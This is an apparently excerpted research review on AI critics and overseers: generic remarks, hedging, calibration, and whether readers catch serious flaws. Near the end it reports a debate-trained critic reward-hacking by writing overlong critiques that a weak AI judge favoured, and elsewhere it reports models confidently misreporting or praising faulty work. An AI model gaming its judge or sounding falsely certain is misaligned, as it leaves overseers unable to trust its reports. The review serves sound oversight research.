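*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-5 that wrote reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review at the AAAI-26 conference. Each paper also had at least two human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

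The survey had no question about generic comments, but 320 people left usable written feedback. They most often praised the AI for turning criticisms into suggestions that authors could act on. The top five complaints included nitpicking, excessive length and a shallow understanding of the paper's field, but not vagueness itself. One author wrote that the review leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

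In 2023, the main complaint was that AI feedback was too vague, while at AAAI-26 people complained more about too many minor points. The two groups used different systems for different purposes, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is what one would expect if better critics replace generic remarks with nitpicks. Only 13.8% of the AAAI-26 reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their view of the paper.

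Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) finds that AI reviews offer less diverse perspectives than human ones. Similar reviews aren't necessarily generic, because two critics can independently find the same real flaw. But an editor who already has one AI review will probably learn less from a second than from a human one.

### Why models write generic remarks

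One explanation is that generic remarks are almost never wrong, so a critic that loses points for false statements has a reason to stay general. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Another explanation is that asking for problems implies that there are some. Jin and Chen came closest to testing this. In all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of tasks, asking for an explanation and a fix led to more false rejections than asking only for a verdict. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the request for a fix apparently affected the verdict before the model had named any problem. However, the experiment measured only false rejections, so it doesn't show that such requests also produce generic remarks.

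The results from Crupi and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their prompt explicitly allowed the answer "none", yet ChatGPT gave it for only 4% of the changes. Human reviewers had found something to improve in every change, so "none" would have been the wrong answer, and the low rate doesn't show that ChatGPT criticizes too readily.

A critic may also be vague because it lacks information. If it sees only one file, it can't tell whether another file already performs a security check, and "ensure there are appropriate security checks" may be the most specific comment it can justify. Crupi and colleagues tested this by giving ChatGPT the description of each change, all the files involved and as many of the files they import as would fit. The generic share of the unmatched comments fell from 32% to 21%. ChatGPT also made far fewer comments, so the published figures imply that generic comments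 fell from about two per change to about one for every two changes.

More context did not make it a better critic, though. It now answered "none" for 56% of the changes, and the share of human comments it fully matched fell from 10% to 4%. The share of its unmatched comments that were not meaningful rose from 25% to 48%. Missing context may explain some generic remarks, but in this experiment added context reduced them mostly because the critic commented less often.

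Finally, models may have learned to make such remarks from people. When Wong and colleagues prepared human code reviews as training data, they found that many comments were not useful or gave no clear guidance. They had a model discard nitpicks, comments the programmer couldn't act on, and general suggestions that didn't identify a specific issue. Training on the remaining comments did not by itself improve precision (11.1%, compared with 11.3% before). They didn't train a model on the unfiltered comments for comparison, so the role of imitation is still untested.

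### The case for checklists

One could defend generic remarks as a kind of checklist. Pilots go through the same list before every flight, and although nearly every item is fine, even experienced crews occasionally find something they forgot. Perhaps a critic that always mentions permissions and error handling helps programmers in the same way.

A critic that writes "ensure there are appropriate security checks" leaves the overseer to find out whether the checks are there. The remark is like "Are the flaps set?" on a pilot's checklist, a generic question that the pilot still has to answer for the aircraft at hand. A checklist belongs in the critic's instructions, and the critique should contain only the items that failed, each stated as a specific claim such as "the flaps are not set".

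The AAAI-26 system took roughly this approach, examining each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages before compiling and revising a single review. Biswas and colleagues tested it on published papers in which a model had planted flaws. The system identified 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It also had a code interpreter and web search, so the improvement can't all be credited to the checklist. Such instructions also have a drawback, since telling Dong's critic what to look for raised false alarms along with detection.

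A checklist should also be limited to items whose absence is a defect. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts automated checks for fake citations, plagiarism and missing materials, but objects to using general signs of rigor to decide which research is good. For example, some proposals would require preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. This helps readers interpret a test of a prediction, but much machine-learning research is exploratory and advances by repeatedly building benchmarks and studying errors. "This study was not preregistered" would be true of many such papers, both good and bad.

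## Hedging and calibration

A nitpick wastes an overseer's time however it is worded. Hedging can lead the overseer to discount a remark that is correct and important. But critics are often wrong, so hedges are useful when they show the overseer which remarks a critic is unsure of.

Words such as "may" and "possibly" can report real uncertainty, soften the tone, or protect the writer from being wrong. Here is one remark about the "/safedir" function, reworded for each purpose:

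| Purpose | Remark | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Report uncertainty | startswith("/safedir") also accepts /safedir_private/keys.txt. I can't see the server, but there is about a 40% chance that it has a directory with a name like that. | The function rejects that path, or far more or far fewer than 40% of the claims made with this confidence turn out to be true. |
| Soften the tone | It might be worth another look at startswith("/safedir"), which seems to accept /safedir_private/keys.txt too. | The function rejects that path. |
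| Protect the writer | Depending on the environment, using startswith() could potentially lead to security issues. | Nothing. |

One way to tell these apart is to delete the hedge. Deleting the 40% removes some information about the server. Deleting "might" and "seems" makes the second remark blunter but doesn't change its claim. Deleting "could potentially" turns the last remark into a testable claim, which the critic may have had no grounds to make.

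An overseer reading a critique can't run this check, because the same "may" could have any of the three purposes. An overseer who mistakes politeness for doubt will discount a flaw the critic was sure of.

### Calibration and discrimination

A critic is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 40% of the claims it makes with 40% confidence should be true. Discrimination is how much higher its stated confidence is for true claims than for false ones. A critic can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination.

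Suppose a critique has 100 remarks, of which 10 are right. Critic X gives every remark a 10% chance of being right. Critic Y gives an 80% chance to ten remarks, of which eight are right, and about 2% to the other ninety, of which two are right. Both critics are calibrated, but an overseer with time to check ten remarks will find eight correct ones using Y's estimates and an average of one using X's.

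The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average, over all remarks, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the remark was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

- **Critic X:** 10 × (0.10 − 1)² + 90 × (0.10 − 0)² = 8.1 + 0.9 = 9.0. Divided by 100 remarks, that is 0.09.
- **Critic Y:** 8 × (0.80 − 1)² + 2 × (0.80 − 0)² + 2 × (0.02 − 1)² + 88 × (0.02 − 0)² = 0.32 + 1.28 + 1.92 + 0.04 = 3.56. Divided by 100, that is about 0.036.

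The Brier score can mislead, though, because it mixes calibration with discrimination. Suppose Critic Z gives 99% to the same ten remarks that Y favored and 50% to the other ninety. Z is badly calibrated, and its Brier score is about 0.245, much worse than X's. Yet an overseer who starts with Z's most confident remarks will find the same eight correct ones as with Y. Anyone who knows Z's record can also correct its numbers by reading 99% as 80% and 50% as 2%, but no such correction would help with X.

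Researchers therefore often measure discrimination separately, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. X scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Y and Z each score 0.89. Of the 900 possible pairs of a right and a wrong remark, each gives the right remark higher confidence in 704 and both remarks equal confidence in 192.

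The distinction matters when trying to repair a model's confidence after training. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw confidence scores into probabilities. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that a single curve is unreliable or untested for tasks such as program repair, and that curves fitted locally, to confidence scores for smaller parts of an edit, give lower calibration error. Even when a single curve works, it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it could turn Z into Y but couldn't help X.

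### How readers respond to hedges

The main experiments on readers' reactions used question answering and fact-checking, not critiques. Accepting an AI's answer is only roughly similar to acting on a critic's remark, so any conclusions about critiques are inferences from these experiments.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. Everyone was free to look things up, and three of the four groups also saw an AI search engine's answers, four of which were right. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

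| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved overall accuracy compared with plain answers. The impersonal ones had smaller effects, which were not significant.

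The hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers were right. They helped by making people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. In the impersonal group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives about 69%. Both break-even points are rough because the underlying estimates have wide margins of error.

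A hedged report of a real flaw is like a hedged right answer, so the drop in acceptance from 94.8% to 83.1% is the relevant result for serious flaws. Most readers still accepted the hedged answer, which suggests that hedging a correct criticism would make readers less likely to accept it, though most still would.

Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI used them. A majority (102) thought it couldn't answer that specific question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it hedged for other reasons, such as to seem human or to avoid responsibility for mistakes. Most therefore took the hedges as signs of real uncertainty, which would be a mistake with a critic that hedges to be polite.

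First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future. Based on this study, Microsoft recommends such hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

### Hedges that contain information

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested the effect of matching a model's wording to its own confidence. Across the experiments, 301 people read a model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers measured the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, or to its answer being true. Participants never saw these probabilities.

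With the models' default explanations, internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model, while readers' estimates had an AUC of only about 0.59 or 0.60. The models had usable information about which answers were probably wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some gave no reasons and had a median of nine words, while the longest kind had medians of 64 to 115 words. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, as one would hope, but also when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those without reasons). If critiques work the same way, a false alarm is more convincing when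 its explanation is longer.

Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed existing responses, looking only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better between right and wrong answers. Random hedges like those in the medical experiment can change how much people trust an AI overall, but informative hedges can also show them which of its claims to trust.

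Readers can also feel confident when the wording is vague. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether AI-written postconditions, which state what must hold after a function runs, were correct. Some came with a plain-English comment. When the comment was underspecified, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment, but more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 on a five-point scale). A self-protective remark about "potential security issues" might similarly make an overseer feel that they have understood the problem.

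### When readers discount hedges

How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The order isn't always obvious, as "I would answer it's" reached 68%, higher than "I'm pretty sure it's".

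Readers' reactions also depend on the language they are reading. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up.

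Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Hedges are more common in Japanese, including in GPT-4o's output. Weak phrases made up 59% of the model's confidence phrases in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount hedges in a language where hedging is routine.

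A critic that hedges every remark could have the same effect, teaching the overseer to ignore hedges even when the doubt is real. The overseer would then not discount a serious flaw because the critic hedged, but would also miss the warning when a remark is doubtful. The study compared languages, not critics, so it is a guess that the effect would carry over.

### Explaining uncertainty versus giving a number

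Perhaps a critic should explain why it is unsure. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people who each reviewed eight AI fact-checks. Every fact-check had a verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open. One group also got an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. A second group got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

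The explanations made no significant difference to whether people used the AI's verdict. People used it 51.8% of the time when the AI explained its uncertainty, 57.8% when it explained the verdict, and 54.2% when it explained neither. The certainty percentage had a clearer effect. People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was below. Warren and colleagues had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage didn't indicate which verdicts were right.

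The experiment suggests that an explanation of uncertainty adds little once the reader has a percentage. It doesn't show what an explanation would do on its own, because every participant saw the percentage. Explanations also seem to have replaced some checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups.

That last result is a problem for critics, whose value depends on the overseer checking their claims. A short remark that points to a line of code may lead to more checking than a careful paragraph explaining why the critic is uncertain.

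### How well models' hedges match what they know

Informative hedges help readers, but only if models can produce them. Rathi and colleagues prompted three models to include a confidence phrase in their answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, though 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever kind of phrase they used.

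Those are older models, and the researchers judged their phrases by what people take them to mean. A model might instead use hedging words consistently but with its own meanings. If it reliably used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident and "probably" when it was 60% confident, an overseer could learn those meanings and correct for them, as with Critic Z.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used 11 question sets to test whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hedge in ways that reliably reflect their confidence. They had each model answer the same question several times, and counted the model as confident in a statement if its other answers seldom contradicted that statement. For each hedge, they then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

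Average confidence was similar across different hedges. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hedge's meaning also shifted between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the typical error was 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on a different kind.

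For most models, hedges ranked in a similar order from one task to another, partly because sentences without a hedge usually ranked high. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether a model hedges at all is a more reliable signal than which hedge it uses. The study measured confidence only by whether a model's answers agreed with one another, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would count as confident.

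Some of the trouble seems to come from turning probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to describe the likelihood shown by a sample of predicted probabilities, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". In a separate task, the models chose a phrase for how uncertain the prediction was. The models usually gave the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the probabilities rose. They did much worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Giving them the summary statistics, so they didn't have to calculate them, did not solve the problem.

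Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. According to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models claim higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a novice, while their performance barely changes. Telling a critic that it is a senior engineer may therefore make it sound surer without improving its critiques.

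### The case that models hedge too little

Much of this research suggests that models hedge too little, contrary to the argument from noise, which treats hedging as an excess. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current models often default to confident, fluent output and cannot express uncertainty reliably. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

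*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of models' overconfidence to a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration. The study also suggests that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant may strengthen this bias. It remains an open question whether different rewards could weaken it.

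It is harder to establish whether critics are overconfident in the same way. There seem to be no published counts of hedges in AI critiques, and no studies of whether hedged remarks are wrong more often than unhedged ones. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that calibration has had little attention even in software engineering generally.

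The closest available measurements to hedging are of directness and tone. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers were significantly more likely than human reviewers to point out a weakness and suggest a correction without asking a question, while human reviewers more often asked for clarification. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) classed 99.8% of review bots' comments as civil and 32.5% as prescriptive, but only 8.6% as clarification. Direct or civil comments may or may not be hedged, but if AI reviewers were habitually tentative, they would probably ask more questions than this.

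Individual failures also look more like overconfidence than hedging. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined AI reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. One file referred to an old "services/" directory that did not exist. A human reviewer caught the mistake, but the AI reviewer OpenCode praised the file's folder structure as correct. The paper offers this as an illustration and gives no rate for such errors. CriticGPT's "/safedir" critique was a milder case, presenting every issue it listed as one that had to be fixed.

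Overconfidence could well be more dangerous than hedging in practice. A critique that hedges about a serious flaw still mentions it, whereas confident praise gives the overseer a reason to stop looking. A confident false alarm takes time to refute or, worse, leads the overseer to reject good work.

However, this doesn't refute the second premise of the argument from noise, that the wording of a critic's remarks doesn't show which ones matter. If Critic X gave all 100 of its remarks a confidence of 100% instead of 10%, its Brier score would rise from 0.09 to 0.90, but its AUC would still be 0.5. A critic that sounds certain about everything is no more useful for choosing which remarks to check than one that hedges everything. But uniform hedging may lead the overseer to discount the serious flaw, while uniform certainty makes the overseer more likely to run out of time on remarks that are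 wrong.

### Words, numbers and severity labels

Numbers have a clear advantage over words because anyone can score them. An overseer who records the claims a critic gives a 40% probability can check how many were true. A claim hedged with "may" can't be scored this way until someone decides what probability the word stands for, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people vary widely in how they interpret the same words. But they also note that people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread probabilities.

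Numerical confidence can also be unclear. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, one fact-check gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. The researchers had derived that figure from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. A reader who mistook it for the probability that the verdict was right would have reason to believe the claim. Switching from words to numbers also doesn't help when a model reports near-maximum confidence every time.

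Checking how often a model repeats a remark across runs may be better than asking how confident it is. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs, then checked which reported bugs the projects' maintainers had fixed over the following 18 months. In an average run of GPT-5.6 Luna, 7.0% of the reported bugs matched a fix, compared with 10.5% of the bugs it reported in all ten of its runs. Repetition is therefore a usable signal, although here it was weak and took ten runs to obtain instead of one.

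The same study shows why even perfectly calibrated confidence about whether a remark is true would not be enough. A panel of AI judges, which largely agreed with a human grader, considered 85% of the reported bugs real, but at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a fix. Some unmatched reports may have described important bugs that the maintainers didn't know about, and Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect bug finder would have matched only 26% to 47%. Still, a critic that truthfully wrote "85% likely to be real" beside every bug would, like Critic X, be calibrated but no help in deciding which bugs to look at first.

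Severity labels address that problem. They grade how much a flaw would matter if it were real, whereas hedges and probabilities express how likely it is to be real. An overseer needs both, because a doubtful security hole can be more urgent to check than a misspelled comment that is certain but trivial. Paina and colleagues had their agents report severity and confidence separately, so that a single word such as "potential" did not have to convey both.

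The evidence for severity rankings is better than the evidence for hedges. Even in the long reviews that Yang and colleagues asked for, Claude Opus 5 ranked its remarks by severity far better than chance.

The second premise therefore seems mostly true of hedges, though the evidence comes from question answering, not critiques. The presence of a hedge gives some indication of a model's doubt, but the choice of hedge gives little, and neither shows whether a remark is important. The premise is much weaker for a critic that must rank its remarks by severity, because an overseer can then use the order and rely less on the wording.

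## Whether readers miss a serious flaw among minor remarks

The third premise of the argument from noise is that overseers with limited time miss a serious flaw, or discount it, because of the remarks around it. But readers can also lose a flaw for reasons that have little to do with minor remarks. Suppose a programmer has to accept or reject the "/safedir" function after reading a critique of it. At least four things could go wrong:

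| What goes wrong | Example | Would deleting the minor remarks help? |
|---|---|---|
| The reader never reaches the remark | Time runs out during the remarks about variable names | Yes |
| The reader discounts the remark | /safedir_private looks like one more small complaint | Probably |
| The reader accepts or rejects the remark without checking it | The programmer assumes that abspath() prevents the problem | Only if the minor remarks used up the time for checking |
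| The reader stops looking where the critic reported nothing | The programmer fixes the startswith() check and never thinks of symbolic links | No |

The distinction matters because fixing one problem can worsen the other. A shorter critique is easier to finish but usually leaves out more flaws, which is dangerous if readers don't look for flaws it doesn't mention.

### Developers who start from an AI's review

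The most relevant experiment with professional programmers is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024). Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, reviewed small programs such as a to-do list and a number converter. The researchers had inserted 48 issues into the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs.

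Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every inserted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated.

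The team analyzed 72 reviews, 24 for each condition:

| | Working alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of inserted issues they reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes spent (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Different lines of code that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

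Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues and wrote more (about 28 sentences instead of 16), but they found no more of the inserted issues. The additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers graded severity from 1, for something that needn't be fixed before approval, to 3, for a showstopper. The inserted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's other issues 1.6. (Issues that developers working alone had found beyond the inserted ones averaged 1.8.)

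Developers didn't save time, even with the complete review. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down either. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reading, understanding and double-checking the comments took up any time the developers might have saved.

GPT-4's reviews contained only 42% of the inserted issues on average. They missed, for example, that the number converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 did raise, so its minor remarks don't seem to have distracted them from many of the important ones.

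A rough calculation suggests that developers given GPT-4's review stopped looking for other issues. Developers working alone found about half of the inserted issues. If those with the review had kept the 42% it contained and found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reported 71%. They reported 50%, which means they found only about one in seven of the issues that GPT-4 had missed. This calculation mixes a mean with a median, and the issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. Still, it fits with the finding that developers with an AI review mostly commented on the places it had pointed to, while those working alone covered more of the code.

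The study was small, and its published estimates are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer would report a given issue. About 70% of the inserted issues made the code harder to maintain without making it misbehave, so many of them were not serious flaws. GPT-4 is also now an old model, and a current critic would probably find more than 42% of such issues, leaving fewer for the developers to miss.

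The result for the complete review depends less on the model. The review's four remarks were all correct, and developers almost always kept them. This could mean that people handle a short, accurate critique well, or that they keep whatever they are given. The developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when working alone, so they probably didn't leave the remarks in place unread.

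Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished. This would stop the AI from narrowing the reviewer's search, but it wouldn't save time. It also wouldn't help much if minor remarks were the problem, because the reviewer would still have to read them all.

### Running out of time or attention

A reader is more likely to miss a remark near the end of a long critique, as in the earlier example of an overseer with time for three checks. Ordinary code review provides some evidence for this. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, who varied the order in which 106 practitioners and students saw the files in a proposed change. Reviewers were more likely to find a bug in the files they saw first. The effect may be smaller for a critique, because remarks are much shorter than files. But a critic that lists its remarks in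 the order of the code could easily leave the serious one until last.

In another experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, Spadini and colleagues showed some reviewers the comments earlier reviewers had left. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

Research on the length of a single explanation is less helpful than it first appears. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an AI's reasoning and conclusion. Seven of the conclusions were wrong. By the study's estimates, people had a 25% chance of noticing a wrong conclusion after a short explanation, 54% after a medium one and 31% after a long one.

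This is weak evidence that long text hides errors. Even the longest explanation had only 150 words, and the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 36% to 71% for medium explanations and 17% to 49% for long ones. The seven wrong conclusions were split among three lengths, so each estimate comes from only a few questions, and the ones with medium explanations may have had more obvious errors. The participants were also looking for a mistake in the explanation itself, whereas a critique is supposed to point the mistake out.

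### Objections that nobody checks

Experiments with AI judges make it easier to study what happens after a serious objection has reached the reader, because a model receives the whole critique as input, while a person may run out of time before the last remark.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming-contest problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. A second copy of the model acted as critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers that the first model had defended without any critic.

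They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct answers and how well it recognizes incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores poorly, even if most of the answers are correct. The researchers also examined the judges' written reasoning to see how often they had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarizing the arguments:

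| Critic / judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

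(The last two columns cover only cases in which the judge reached the correct verdict.)

The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing is less certain than it looks, because it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Critics helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers.

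In the two pairings with no gain, the judges checked much less once a critic joined. But those critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had little to offer even a careful judge. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a problem that asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program under review rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and an easy edge case, then accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an input that would fail. With three nodes, for example, the sum has to be at least 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. The judge worked this out for itself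 and rejected the program.

In another case, the program was correct for every n from 1 upward but wrong for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table that seemed to verify the program, but the row for n = 0 relied on a special case that wasn't in the code. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection. Tracing the program for n = 0 would have shown that it skips the loop and prints 4.

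Deleting minor remarks would probably not have changed what happened to that objection. The judge had read it and even discussed it, but never compared it with the code, though it was about as easy to check as an objection can be. This suggests that making a remark specific is not enough, because the reader still has to check it, however easy that is.

The same study offers indirect evidence about padding. In the full version, the proposer and critic each made a further speech after their opening ones, but leaving out these later speeches made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. In the three pairings where critics helped, the judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. So the extra argument didn't noticeably help the judges or distract them from the critic's first objection. This is only a weak test of the third premise, because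 the later speeches dealt with the same dispute, whereas nitpicks would have changed the subject.

Length can be a more serious problem when a critic is trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve math problems and to criticize the solutions. The critic earned more reward the more often a weaker AI judge rejected the solution. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long text. Here the excess length led the judge to see flaws in solutions that had none, rather than hiding real flaws.

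Kenton and colleagues also found a case where another round did help. They weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. During training, this judge stayed more accurate when the solver could reply to the critic, whereas the reply made no difference with the normal judge. A reply may therefore be worth reading when the reader can't check the critic's claims alone, as human overseers often can't.

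### Why checking may not be enough

People who check an AI's claims sometimes become more convinced of a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

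GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After doing research, participants were right 74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by always accepting its answer. Research also raised their average confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and favor information that supports what they already believe. Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

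Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer, which is the closest the study came to giving people a critique. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the correct answer, though each set of six contained at least one such question. GPT-4 labeled some questions as high priority, but the experts considered only 55% of those useful.

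This group was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the group without the research questions. The result fits the argument from noise, that people can't pick out or act on useful guidance when it is mixed with useless guidance. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have added to participants' mental load and led them to follow it mechanically. However, even the useful questions often took a long time to research, and the topics were difficult for laypeople. The study had no third group that received only the useful questions, so there is no way to know whether the useless ones did any harm.

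A similar bias could affect someone reading a critique. A programmer who already believes the code is sound might take five nitpicks as a sign that the critic looked hard and found nothing worse. The study didn't test this, but if it happens, minor remarks could do harm even when the reader has plenty of time.

Programmers can also misjudge a claim when nothing else distracts them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 programmers each judged claims about what short Python functions return. They recognized 74% of the correct claims but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. Those who accepted an incorrect claim took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the mistake took 123.

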